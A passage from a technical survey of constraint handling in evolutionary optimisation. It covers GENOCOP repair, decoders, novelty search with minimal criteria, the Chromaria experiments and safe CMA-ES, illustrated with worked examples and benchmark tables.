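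These operators need the feasible region to be convex. If we keep the bounds on x₁ and x₂, drop the limit x₂ ≤ x₁ + 4, and reverse the parabola rule to x₂ ≤ x₁², then (−2, 4) and (2, 4) are both feasible, but their average, (0, 4), is not. Mutation also fails. With x₂ at 4, x₁ must be between −3 and −2 or between 2 and 3, so a uniform draw from −3 to 3 is infeasible two times out of three.

The program could restore the guarantee by confining each draw to the stretch around the parent's current value. But if x₂ also has to be at least 1, the region splits into left and right pieces, and a search that starts in the right piece can never reach the left one. Whole-number variables cause similar trouble, since the average of 2 and 3 is not a whole number.

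### Repairing infeasible candidates

Michalewicz and Nazhiyath's *Genocop III* extends the method to nonlinear constraints by repairing candidates. The program keeps two populations. The search points satisfy the linear constraints, which the closed operators maintain, and the reference points satisfy all the constraints. When a search point S is infeasible, the program picks a reference point R, favouring the better ones, and tries random points Z = aS + (1 − a)R on the line between them until one is feasible. S then receives Z's score.

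In the region with the reversed parabola, suppose S is (0, 4) and R is (3, 4). Z is feasible whenever a is at most one third, so the repair takes three tries on average. If Z scores better than R, it replaces R. It also replaces S with 20 per cent probability. Because the repair is random, the same search point can get different scores in different generations.

The best evidence for the approach comes from g10, the problem where the objective strongly favours infeasible candidates. Its lowest feasible value is about 7,049. Michalewicz ran several methods on this problem ten times each in *Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints*, with a population of 70 for 5,000 generations. GENOCOP II enforces the linear constraints through its operators and penalises violations of the others. Michalewicz and Nazhiyath later ran GENOCOP III with the same population size and number of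 generations.

| Method | Lowest value returned | Constraints violated by the median result |
|---|---|---|
| Homaifar and colleagues' static penalty | 2,283 | 3 |
| Joines and Houck's dynamic penalty | 3,117 | 3 |
| Powell and Skolnick's penalty | 2,101 | 3 |
| Death penalty, from a feasible start | 7,873 | 0 |
| GENOCOP II | 7,378 | 0 |
| GENOCOP III | 7,287 | 0 |

The three penalty methods at the top ended with infeasible solutions. Michalewicz attributes the failure of the first two to the linear constraints, which GENOCOP II always satisfies. But he chose the static penalty's weights arbitrarily, so better-tuned weights might have narrowed the gap. GENOCOP III could not yet handle nonlinear equalities, and for some problems the user had to find the first reference point.

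### Decoders and boundary operators

A decoder keeps the operators unchanged and changes how the genotype is interpreted. In *Evolutionary Algorithms, Homomorphous Mappings, and Constrained Parameter Optimization*, Koziel and Michalewicz use an ordinary genetic algorithm to search a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Their decoder interprets each point of the cube as a direction and a fraction. It starts from a feasible reference point, finds where the feasible region ends in that direction, and moves that fraction of the way there.

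With the original parabola and the reference point (0, 2), the genotype (0, 0.5) means going straight up from the reference point, halfway to the edge of the region. The edge is at (0, 4), so the phenotype is (0, 3).

In a non-convex region the line may leave and re-enter several times. The decoder then joins the feasible stretches end to end and measures the fraction along the joined length. This removes the gaps but can break the rule that small changes in the code should make small changes in the result. For example, if the first 20 per cent and the last 30 per cent of a line are feasible, a code value of 0.40 gives the point 20 per cent along the line, and 0.41 gives the point 70.5 per cent along.

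The feasibility guarantee also becomes conditional. To find the crossings, the program cuts each line into 20 parts and assumes each constraint crosses its limit at most once in each part. If a line leaves the region and returns within a single part, the program misses both crossings and treats the gap as feasible. The program can also miss a feasible stretch that lies inside one part, and then no genotype can reach it. Using more parts reduces the risk but takes longer to compute.

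Koziel and Michalewicz got good results with their decoder on 10 of 11 benchmark problems. The exception was g05, which has three nonlinear equalities. Stochastic ranking later outperformed the decoder on most of the benchmarks, so excluding infeasible candidates does not by itself lead to the best answers.

Schoenauer and Michalewicz search along the boundary with closed operators on a curved surface. In their first problem, the product of the variables must be at least 0.75, and the search stays where it equals 0.75. Crossover of parents x and y gives a child with coordinates xᵢᵃ · yᵢ¹⁻ᵃ, so the child's product is 0.75ᵃ × 0.75¹⁻ᵃ = 0.75. For example, the parents (1.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 3), with a = ½, give about (0.612, 1.225). Mutation multiplies one variable by a random factor and divides another by the same factor.

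A crossover that averages the squares of the coordinates keeps the sum of squares at 1. On a 20-variable version of g03, every run with this crossover reached 0.99 within 6,000 generations. No run could exceed the true maximum of 1 by more than rounding error, whereas a search that tolerates small constraint violations routinely does.

These operators depend on a simple formula for the surface. For most surfaces the calculation is too heavy, and numerical errors would move candidates off the surface. A search confined to the boundary also can't find an optimum in the interior.

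### Bias in closed operators

An operator can keep every child feasible and still strongly favour some parts of the region, as arithmetic crossover favours the middle. If the program draws parents independently and picks a at random between 0 and 1, crossover alone reduces the variance of each coordinate by a third per generation on average. Optima are often on the boundary, so the program also needs an operator that moves candidates towards it. Michalewicz and colleagues tested boundary mutation on a small linear problem with a best value of 9. All ten runs with boundary mutation found the optimum, after 32 generations on average, while no run without it had done so after 100 generations, when their results ranged from 8.803 to 8.996.

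A decoder's bias depends on its reference point. If that point is close to one side of the region, the decoder maps a large part of the cube into the narrow strip on that side. On g10, Koziel and Michalewicz averaged 9,142 with random reference points, and 8,164 with four times as many generations. Using the best earlier solution as the reference point lowered the average to 7,499 with no extra generations, although finding that solution had taken 20 runs.

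Describing a surface by angles can create a much stronger bias. *Boundary Operators for Constrained Parameter Optimization Problems*, by Schoenauer and Michalewicz, includes a set of operators that describe points on a 100-dimensional sphere this way, with x₁ = cos t₁, x₂ = sin t₁ cos t₂, and one more sine in each later coordinate. If the angles are random between 0 and 90 degrees, each coordinate is typically about half the size of the one before, so the hundredth is about 10⁻³⁰. On a problem whose best solution has 1 in the last coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the population quickly converged on a point with 1 in the first coordinate. In tests with the optimum at other coordinates, performance depended heavily on which coordinate held the 1.

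*Quantifying the Impact of Boundary Constraint Handling Methods on Differential Evolution* (2021) reports that, even for plain upper and lower bounds, the choice of handling method substantially changes how well differential evolution performs.

It is less clear whether keeping the population feasible does harm in itself. After GENOCOP II did poorly on g07, which has three linear and five nonlinear constraints, Michalewicz thought the linear constraints had kept the population from moving closer to the optimum. However, the median result violated a constraint, which must have been one of the nonlinear ones, since the program only penalised those. Results also improved markedly when he made the penalty grow faster between stages. GENOCOP III, which enforces the same linear constraints, reached a feasible value of 25.88 on this problem, where the optimum is 24.31. The penalty schedule therefore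 seems a likelier cause of the poor result than the closed operators.

### What perfect enforcement leaves open

The induction proof covers only the constraints as written. On g04, Koziel and Michalewicz's decoder returned −31,021, well below the published minimum of −30,665.5. They checked the original source and found that a later paper had misprinted a coefficient in one constraint as 0.00026 instead of 0.0006262. The constraint caps an expression at 92. The decoder enforced the misprinted version, under which their solution gives 91.9995, just inside the limit. With the correct coefficient, it gives 93.28.

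The 20-metre lens described earlier evolved without any limit on thickness. Lehman and colleagues explain that the evolved system outperformed designs that another kind of optimisation algorithm had identified as probably the best possible. An upper bound on thickness is about the simplest constraint there is, and if anyone had stated one, GENOCOP's operators could never have produced a lens that exceeded it.

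The carbon case was harder to fix. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and hoped for something like a buckyball, a hollow carbon cage. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and the search used the energy computed from it as the fitness. The search found very low energies by placing all the atoms at a single point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model did not rule out that case. The physicists patched the model to prevent overlapping atoms and ran the search again. It again found very low energies, this time by violating a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

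Closed operators would not have made the first patch easy, because a rule that atoms must stay a minimum distance apart is not convex. If one parent has atom 1 on the left and atom 2 on the right, and the other parent has them swapped, arithmetic crossover can average the two and put both atoms at the same point, which the rule forbids. GENOCOP III or a decoder could handle the distance rule, but neither would have prevented the second violation, because nobody had yet written a rule against it.

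Some expert knowledge is also difficult to write as an inequality, or as any constraint at all. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard geological criterion as the fitness. The best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. An expert saw at once that they didn't look like real geology, and said nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them.

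Lehman and colleagues argue that such results are useful because they prompt discussion and lead to a more explicit understanding of the problem. The misprint is a good example, since the strange result led directly to a correction that helped later users of g04. They also describe Karl Sims's simulated swimming creatures, which exploited errors in the physics calculation to reach impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. After Sims fixed this and a similar flaw, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

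The carbon case shows that one correction may not be enough, and the method gives people no way to work out how many more they will need. Readers can't judge from the collection how common either outcome is, because its editors picked the most striking stories from 90 submissions.

The argument also depends on someone recognising a bad result. Koziel and Michalewicz knew the published minimum of g04, and anyone can see that a 20-metre lens is absurd. If the missing limit had instead resulted in a lens a few millimetres too thick for its housing, the error might have gone unnoticed until someone tried to assemble the design.

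## Minimal criteria: novelty search in mazes and the Chromaria experiments

The methods in the last two sections restrain a search that can often improve its score by breaking a rule. Another approach is to remove that reward by no longer scoring candidates on an objective. A limit can then become a condition for reproducing, and a candidate that breaks it gets no credit for improving cost, speed or weight. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley arrived at this design for a different reason. They thought objectives often mislead a search.

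### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008) argued that an objective function can stop a search from reaching the objective, a problem called deception. Mazes are the usual example. *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, by Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, uses a simulated robot whose fitness is 1,500 minus the distance between its final position and the exit. A robot stuck in a dead end 50 units from the exit scores 1,450, while one on the correct path but still 200 units away scores 1,300, so selection favours the robot in the dead end. Some techniques reduce deception, but Lehman and Stanley (2011) objected that they don't remove its cause. Stanley later used images that people had evolved to broaden the case against fixed objectives.

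Novelty search drops the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from the others. The novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

where d is the distance between two behaviours and μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is closest to that of x. In maze experiments the behaviour is often just the robot's final position, and most experimenters set k to 15. The neighbours come from the current population and usually also from an archive of earlier candidates, which discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored.

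Suppose k is 2 and two earlier robots finished at (0, 0) and (0, 6). A new robot that finishes between them at (0, 3) is 3 units from each, so its novelty is 3. One that finishes at (8, 0) is 8 and 10 units from them, so its novelty is 9. But if two more robots then stop at (8, 0), its two nearest neighbours are at distance zero and its novelty falls to zero.

Novelty search works well when new behaviour tends to lead towards a solution, but in a large space it can waste most of its effort. One of the six mazes that Gomes and colleagues built has no outer wall, and 99.5 per cent of the positions a robot can reach there are irrelevant to reaching the exit. In the example, a robot that leaves the maze and stops at (80, 0) has a novelty of about 80, far more than any robot still inside.

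### Adding a condition for reproduction

In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley added a minimal criterion to novelty search. A candidate that fails the criterion gets a novelty of zero, and one that passes keeps its ordinary novelty. If the criterion requires robots to stay inside the maze, the novelty of the robot at (80, 0) drops from 80 to zero, and the robot at (8, 0) becomes the better parent.

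They justified the change by arguing that natural evolution is less a competition to be best at something than a process that finds many ways to survive and reproduce. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the criterion as a binary survival threshold with no gradient, so a robot that barely stays inside the maze passes just as one that stops in the middle does.

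In two maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley found that minimal criteria novelty search found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or ordinary fitness-based search. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius explain in *Constrained Novelty Search* that it did better than plain novelty search because the mazes had no outer walls, so plain novelty search explored the area outside and led the robots away from the exit.

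The experiments are good evidence that a minimal criterion can make novelty search more efficient. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the experimenters knew in advance which region was useless, could describe it in one simple rule, and could check the rule exactly from the robot's position. Nothing useful lay outside the maze, so the rule hardly hindered the search.

The minimal criterion rejects candidates in the same way as the death penalty described earlier, but selection treats those that pass differently. A death penalty combined with an objective pushes the population towards the best feasible point, while a minimal criterion combined with novelty spreads it over the whole permitted region.

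### Getting the first candidate to pass

The method also shares the death penalty's main weakness, because the search has no guidance until some candidate passes. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggested starting a difficult search with a candidate that already passes. Somebody has to find that candidate first, perhaps with a separate evolutionary search.

Liapis and colleagues evolved maps for a strategy game in which the players' bases must have open routes to one another and to every resource. Only 10 of a million random 256-tile maps were playable, so a random starting population of 100 has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing one. With crossover as the main operator, the minimal criterion method found a playable map within 100 generations in only 7 of 50 runs.

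With mutation alone, all 50 runs found a playable map, after an average of about 20 generations, or roughly 2,000 maps. Based on how rarely random maps are playable, random generation would be expected to need 100,000. Repeated mutation evidently produces playable maps much more often than random generation does, even without any help from selection. So whether a search needs a starting candidate can depend on its operators as well as its criterion.

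In *PMCNS*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014) start the threshold at the lowest possible fitness and raise it as the candidates improve. In the later maze study, the threshold was the median fitness of the current generation. Candidates above it kept their novelty score, and those below it got zero. About half the population can always pass, so the search never has to begin with blind guessing.

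In the 2014 experiments, this progressive criterion beat fitness-based search, plain novelty search and a weighted sum of novelty and fitness on two tasks with swarms of robots. But in the maze study, over six mazes with 30 runs each, it offered no significant advantage over plain novelty search except that it produced more high-fitness candidates. An equal weighting of novelty and fitness did significantly better, as did a method that treats them as two separate objectives.

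Gomes and colleagues attribute the poor result to deception. The progressive criterion beat plain novelty search in two of the less deceptive mazes but did worse in two highly deceptive ones, because it reintroduces the misleading objective. In the earlier example, if most of the population is in the dead end with a fitness of 1,450, the median is 1,450, and the robot on the correct path fails the criterion with 1,300.

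A progressive criterion is also poorly suited to enforcing a strict limit. It compares candidates with one another, so a robot can pass because the rest of its generation was worse. A designer who needs every robot to stay inside the maze would have to keep that rule as a separate, fixed condition.

### Varying the strictness in Chromaria

Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested how demanding a fixed criterion should be in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*. They ran Chromaria, a simulated world, at different levels of strictness.

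The creatures in Chromaria are small coloured images that move over a coloured surface. Each has 100 colour sensors, a compass and an evolved neural network that controls its movement. To reproduce, a creature has to find a place where the ground resembles its body and plant itself there. The program sorts the pixels of the body, and those of the ground under and in front of it, into eight colours and adds up the differences in their proportions. The attempt succeeds if the total is small enough. If a creature is half magenta and half white and the ground is 60 per cent magenta and 40 per cent white, the total is 0.2.

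A creature that plants successfully becomes part of the ground, which changes where later creatures can plant. It also joins a queue of up to 100 parents, and its offspring start life on top of it. A newborn may well resemble the parent beneath it, so it could easily pass by planting at once. To prevent this, Soros and colleagues added a rule that cancels any planting attempt in a creature's first 25 time steps.

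Every creature that passes the minimal criterion gets at least one chance to reproduce, however well or badly it matched. Because creatures don't compete for a higher score, Chromaria tests the criterion by itself. Every run began with the same creature, which came from a preliminary search and could already plant successfully.

They did 50 runs, each of which had 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. To measure diversity, they divided the possible colour mixes of the creatures' bodies into 216 categories. They counted how many categories each run ever filled, and how many separate clusters the filled categories formed at any one time.

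| Required match | Runs | Categories filled | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

With the criterion set at 95 per cent, the world hardly changed in hundreds of thousands of reproductions. Creatures could differ only slightly from the simple two-colour pattern of the first one, and the ground filled with strong magenta, blue and white. At 87.5 per cent, evolution reached most of the colour categories, while the population at any one time stayed fairly coherent. The 75 per cent runs had the widest range of behaviours.

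With no criterion, every creature had a child whatever it did. These runs filled all the categories but then stagnated too. In all ten runs, the creatures lost the ability to ask to plant, although the program would have granted any request, and crashing into walls became common. In the runs with a criterion, however strict, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled over time.

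Mutation damages working behaviour far more often than it improves it, and only selection removes the damage. Without a test for planting, creatures that could no longer plant had as many children as the rest. An ability that a designer needs but does not test for may therefore disappear, even if the first candidate had it and losing it brings no advantage.

The control runs do not show which part of the criterion prevented this, because they removed the colour match, the 25-step rule and the planting requirement all at once. Soros and colleagues also did not try a colour match between zero and 75 per cent. A rule that only required creatures to plant somewhere might have preserved the behaviour.

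In the 87.5 per cent runs, some creatures met the criterion in an unexpected way. As the ground became more complex, its colours became harder to use as signals. Some creatures then ignored their colour sensors, moved in a smooth arc and planted when they reached a certain compass heading. This was allowed because the program checks only the match at the place where a creature plants, not how the creature found it.

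*Genesis* (2026) and *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) describe the same arrangement, in which an agent survives only if the running cost of its genome stays under a threshold. Part of this cost is 0.005 times the length of the genome to the power 1.5, so a genome of length 100 costs 5 and one of length 400 costs 40. The program rejects any offspring over the threshold, regardless of its other properties. It automatically adjusts the strictness of the constraint during the run to keep between 70 and 90 per cent of the population viable.

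The Chromaria results give a reason to doubt this kind of control. Soros and colleagues found that the share of creatures that pass does not correspond to how strict the criterion is, because a population can adapt until many of its members satisfy even a very strict one. A population with a steady pass rate of 80 per cent could therefore be either varied or stagnant. *Genesis* reports that none of its experiments has yet met its stricter test for open-ended growth, a steady rise in the complexity of the agents. Because the threshold can move, it also does not guarantee any fixed maximum cost.

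### Criteria that two populations set for each other

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and robots together. A robot may reproduce if it can solve a maze in the current population, and a maze may reproduce if a current robot can solve it. Neither population has an objective. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and robots that could solve them.

This makes it much easier to choose a criterion for the mazes. It is hard to write a rule about walls and corridors that admits every reasonable maze and no impossible one, but a robot that reaches the exit proves that its maze can be solved, and nobody has to define what a good maze looks like. The criterion can still reject a good maze that no current robot can solve, so which mazes are acceptable depends on which robots are in the other population.

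Both easy and hard mazes pass this test. POET, an algorithm that Uber presented as building on this work, evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and accepts a new course only if a walker's score on it falls between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit excludes courses that are far too hard for the current walkers, and the upper limit excludes those they can already handle easily. Unlike Brant and Stanley's method, POET also trains each walker to do better on its own course, so pressure for a higher score returns within each accepted course.

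Both of POET's limits restrict difficulty, which keeps the courses useful for training. But a course that a walker finishes by exploiting an error in the simulated physics could still pass if the score was in the right range.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) applies minimal criteria to language models. The program creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones and adding noise, while a larger model writes new tasks for them. Models and tasks each have their own minimal criterion. A judge model reads a new model's answers to three random tasks, and the program discards the new model if the answers are gibberish. If no model can solve a task, the program replaces it with its parent task. Among the models that pass, selection still favours a mixture of high scores and unusual skills.

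The researchers repeated the experiment without the gibberish filter and measured coverage, the percentage of benchmark questions that at least one model in the final team answers correctly.

| Version | Coverage with 3 models | Coverage with 8 models |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| Without the gibberish filter | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| Without any of the special components | 58.46 | 61.98 |

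The filter therefore helped, more so for the small team. But coverage does not measure how many incoherent models got past the judge, which a designer would need to know to tell how well the criterion excluded them. Coverage might also understate the filter's effect on the population, because Dai and colleagues pick the final team by how many synthetic tasks it can solve, and incoherent models would rarely be picked even without the filter.

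Three expert reviewers examined 47 of the tasks and rated 97.8 per cent as correct. This was partly because the larger model also had to attempt its own tasks and fix errors in the code that scored them. The rule against unsolved tasks removes some faulty tasks, but it also removes sound ones that are too hard for the current models. Dai and colleagues call choosing the right criteria an open problem.

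A criterion can also test for an ability the search needs to continue. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps only self-modifying agents that can still edit code.

### Keeping the failures in a second population

A minimal criterion discards candidates that fail it, along with any useful genetic material they carry. Feasible-infeasible search instead keeps them in a separate population. Candidates compete only within their own population, but a child whose feasibility differs from its parents' moves to the other one, so useful genetic material can still pass between the two.

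Liapis and colleagues combined this with novelty search in two ways. In both, the feasible maps compete on novelty. In FINS, the infeasible maps compete on how close they are to being playable, measured by how many necessary routes are blocked. In FI2NS, the infeasible maps also compete on novelty, with their own archive. When the feasible population is smaller, it still produces half of all offspring.

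They compared these versions with plain novelty search and with the minimal criterion method, running each method 50 times with 100 maps for 100 generations. The results differ most for the largest maps with crossover as the main operator. Diversity here is the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps.

| Method | Runs that found a playable map | Playable maps in the final 100 | Diversity |
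|---|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 34 | 0.1 | – |
| Minimal criterion | 7 | 85.9 | 0.176 |
| FINS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.361 |
| FI2NS | 30 | 44.1 | 0.293 |

Plain novelty search found playable maps in most runs and then lost them. An unplayable map that looked more unusual could replace a playable one, because the novelty score did not reward playability. The minimal criterion method rarely found a playable map, but when it did, most of the final population was playable. FINS found one in every run, after 8.5 generations on average, because its unplayable maps were evolving towards playability throughout.

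The gaps between the three constrained methods nearly disappeared with mutation alone. All three then found a playable map in every run, and their diversity scores were between 0.523 and 0.544. FINS was still the fastest, taking about 6 generations compared with 20 for the minimal criterion.

Starting the search with a playable candidate also closes much of the gap. When Liapis and colleagues put one playable map into the initial population and used crossover, the minimal criterion method ended with 95.5 playable maps out of 100. These maps were still less varied than those from FI2NS, with a diversity of 0.274 against 0.431. With mutation alone, the minimal criterion method had the highest diversity of the three methods by a small margin.

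FINS and FI2NS each produced significantly more diverse playable maps than the minimal criterion in 28 of 42 comparisons, which varied in map size, population size, operators and starting population. Most of the exceptions had populations of only 20 or 50, which are too small to divide in two. Liapis and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on how diversity is measured, because counting differing tiles rewards any operator that changes many tiles.

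In game design, the second population's only drawback is the extra computing time, since the program can show the user playable maps and hide the rest. Liapis and colleagues built FINS into a design tool that does this. A second population would be a bad choice where tests could break a robot or harm a patient, because the program deliberately keeps breeding and testing candidates that violate the constraint. The minimal criterion method also produces violators, but it doesn't breed from them once it has enough candidates that pass.

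### Where novelty sends the population

Novelty search has no objective, but it still puts some pressure on a limit. Suppose the permitted behaviours form a corridor, with candidates one metre apart, and novelty is the mean distance to the k = 4 nearest neighbours. A candidate in the middle has neighbours at 1, 1, 2 and 2 metres, so its novelty is 1.5. A candidate at the end has neighbours only on one side, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, so its novelty is 2.5. Selection therefore favours candidates at the limit, and some of their children will land beyond it.

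An enforced criterion stops the process there, because a candidate ten metres past the end gets zero instead of 11.5. This works only if the program measures the criterion correctly. If the check has a flaw, candidates that wrongly pass may behave unlike anything in the archive, and novelty search will reward them. A fitness-based search rewards such candidates only if the flaw raises their score.

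When a fitness-based search finds a flaw in the evaluator that raises fitness, candidates that use it tend to fill the whole population, as happened with the aircraft brakes whose computed forces overflowed to zero. Under novelty search, each new candidate that uses the flaw in the same way makes the others less novel, so selection begins to favour other behaviours. One would therefore expect novelty search to find more of an evaluator's flaws and to depend less on any one of them. A direct test would compare the two searches on a simulator with known errors.

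Requirements left out of the criterion can fail in two ways, depending on how the designer describes behaviour. In the mazes, the description is the robot's final position, so novelty search actively drives robots to every position the criterion permits, including any that the designer would have forbidden on reflection. Neither the description nor the criterion includes the robot's speed or its collisions with the walls. Selection therefore does not directly favour fast or slow robots, and careful driving could decay as planting did in Chromaria.

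A designer can use this difference to test a criterion. If the concern is collisions, adding the number of collisions to the description of behaviour would make the search produce some robots that collide rarely, some that collide often and some that collide constantly. The designer would then quickly see whether the criterion lets the bad ones through. This is useful in a simulator, but with a real robot the collisions would actually happen and could cause damage.

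## Screening candidates before they are tried: safe CMA-ES and chance constraints

A search needs a safety filter when testing a candidate can do harm, as when a drone hits a wall or a new stimulation setting aggravates a patient's spinal injury.

*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) surveys the field of safe optimisation. Breaking a safety constraint causes an irreversible loss, whereas breaking an ordinary feasibility constraint has no serious consequences. Each problem therefore has a failure budget, the number of unsafe trials that people can tolerate. A team with several identical robots can accept breaking a few, but with a patient the budget is usually zero. The survey suggests that people have rarely used evolutionary algorithms here because their random changes often produce very unfamiliar candidates, and the basic versions predict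 nothing about a candidate before trying it.

### Predicting safety from earlier trials

Kaji and colleagues proposed violation avoidance in 2009. Before trying a new candidate, the program finds the nearest one it has already tried. If that one was unsafe, the program discards the new candidate and generates another. The weakness is that a candidate can pass even when it is far from every earlier trial.

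Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, tested the rule on a two-variable problem in which 95 per cent of the search space was unsafe. With the rule, the search made about as many unsafe trials as an evolutionary algorithm with no filter.

A stronger prediction uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that the safety measurement can change per unit of distance. Suppose a motor must stay below 80 degrees, one setting heats it to 74, and the temperature changes by at most 3 degrees per unit of the setting. Every setting less than 2 units away is then safe. But if the true constant is 5, a setting 2 units away could heat the motor to 84.

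SafeOpt, a method from 2015, combines this rule with a statistical model of the safety function. When Kim and colleagues allowed no unsafe trials, SafeOpt and a close variant were the only two of six algorithms to converge efficiently on the problem above. On a second problem, with several separate peaks, both barely improved on their starting points. The Lipschitz constant came from the steepest slope in the whole search space, which was near the edge, so both methods were too cautious in the safe regions, where the slopes were gentler.

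### How safe CMA-ES works

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a few candidates from a multivariate normal distribution in each generation. It ranks them and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best ones. It also widens the distribution in directions where large steps have produced good candidates and narrows it in the others.

Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, added a filter between drawing a candidate and trying it:

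1. Start from safe seeds, which are candidates already known to be safe. Centre the distribution on the best one and, if necessary, shrink it until about 90 per cent of its samples should be safe.
2. Fit a smooth function to the safety measurements of the last five generations, using Gaussian process regression.
3. Take the steepest slope of that function as the estimated Lipschitz constant.
4. Draw a ball around each recent safe candidate. Its radius is the candidate's distance from the safety limit, in units of the measurement, divided by the estimated constant. Together the balls form the inferred safe region.
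5. Draw new candidates. If one falls outside the region, move it in a straight line towards the nearest ball until it reaches the edge.
6. Try the candidates, update the distribution and return to step 2.

In the motor example, the program would move a setting that is 5 units from the tested one to 2 units away. It measures distances relative to the current spread of the distribution, so the balls stretch as the distribution does.

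The fitted function can be less steep than the real one, so two corrections raise the estimate of steepness. The first applies while data are scarce, and adds 26 per cent when there are ten measurements. The second applies after unsafe trials, and multiplies the estimate by about 3.2 if half of a generation was unsafe. It then shrinks gradually over later generations without violations. It can limit repeated accidents but cannot prevent the first accident.

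### Unsafe trials in the benchmarks

Uchida and colleagues tested safe CMA-ES on four standard functions with 5 and 20 variables, using ten safe seeds and 50 runs per setting. In the first test, a candidate was unsafe if its objective value was worse than the median of the search space, so candidates were less likely to be unsafe as the search improved. With 5 variables, safe CMA-ES made no unsafe trials in more than 75 per cent of runs. Violation avoidance did not significantly reduce unsafe trials compared with ordinary CMA-ES.

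With 20 variables, safe CMA-ES made unsafe trials in the first few generations on two of the four functions, and none afterwards. Uchida and colleagues attribute these trials to the model, which was unreliable with so little data. Each generation had only 12 candidates, so even after five generations the model had about 60 measurements from which to learn a function of 20 variables.

The second test put the best candidate exactly on the safety limit and allowed up to 200,000 trials. Safe CMA-ES made a median of zero unsafe trials on every function, while ordinary CMA-ES, violation avoidance and an augmented Lagrangian all continued to make them. This is unsurprising for the augmented Lagrangian, which uses measured violations to adjust its penalties. However, safe CMA-ES was slower, and needed almost twice as many trials on one of the 20-variable functions.

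A median of zero means only that more than half the runs had no unsafe trial. Even if all 50 runs were safe, the failure rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence, which might be acceptable for cheap robots but not for patients.

Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space*, extended the approach to yes-or-no choices, such as which drugs to include in a combination. The distance between two candidates is now the number of choices on which they differ. They ran 25 trials per setting and stopped any run that reached 100 unsafe evaluations. When the objective conflicted with the safety limit, the new method found the best safe solution, while the comparison methods reached the limit of 100 unsafe evaluations.

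These benchmarks suit the method unusually well. Their safety functions count how many of certain choices are "yes", so changing one choice alters the count by at most 1, and the method's model can represent such a count exactly. Drugs that interact would be a harder test.

The binary method also relaxes its filter to avoid getting stuck. Suppose the safest candidate so far is 3 units inside the limit and the estimated effect of one change is 4 units. The radius is then 0.75, which is less than one change, so the program could not try any new candidate near it. To allow one change, the program lowers the estimate to 3. If the original estimate was right, that change could go past the limit by 1 unit.

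### When the assumptions fail

Safe CMA-ES assumes that safety measurements have no noise and that the safety function has no sudden jumps. The force on a robot arm can violate the second assumption, because it is zero until the arm touches a table. Measurements from safe trials would all be zero, so the slope fitted to them could not be used to predict the contact. The method also needs to measure how far an unsafe candidate exceeded the limit, which may be impossible if the trial destroys the equipment.

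Even a perfect filter can keep the search from reaching the best solution when the safe region is in separate pieces. Kim and colleagues started some runs in a safe region separated from the best solution by an unsafe one, and none of the six algorithms reached that solution.

SafeOpt can handle noise and comes with a mathematical safety guarantee, but the guarantee requires an upper bound on a norm of the unknown function (roughly, how much the function varies overall). Fiedler and Menn (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, identify this requirement as a central obstacle to real use. Their alternative needs only a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests getting the constant from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert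 spaces* (2025) argues that both quantities are unknown in practice, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm.

Some recent methods aim for a tolerable rate of violations instead. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that becomes more cautious when the share of unsafe trials exceeds a chosen level. At a level of 5 per cent, a run of 200 trials may include ten violations. The method suits problems where failures have minor consequences, but not those where no failure is acceptable, because it learns from violations.

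### Chance constraints

Sometimes the same candidate is safe in one trial and unsafe in the next. A lorry's load, for instance, depends on how much each item happens to weigh that day. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation:

P(violation) ≤ α

Xie, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for the Chance-Constrained Knapsack Problem*, apply this to a classic packing problem. The task is to choose the most profitable items while keeping the probability of reaching or exceeding the weight limit B at or below α. Simulating thousands of loads for each candidate would be slow, so the program calculates an upper bound on the probability. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality, needs only the mean load μ and its standard deviation σ. For μ below B,

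P(load ≥ B) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (B − μ)²)

With a mean load of 90, a standard deviation of 2 and a limit of 100, the bound is 2²/(2² + 10²) = 4/104, or 3.8 per cent. The candidate meets a chance constraint of 5 per cent but not one of 1 per cent.

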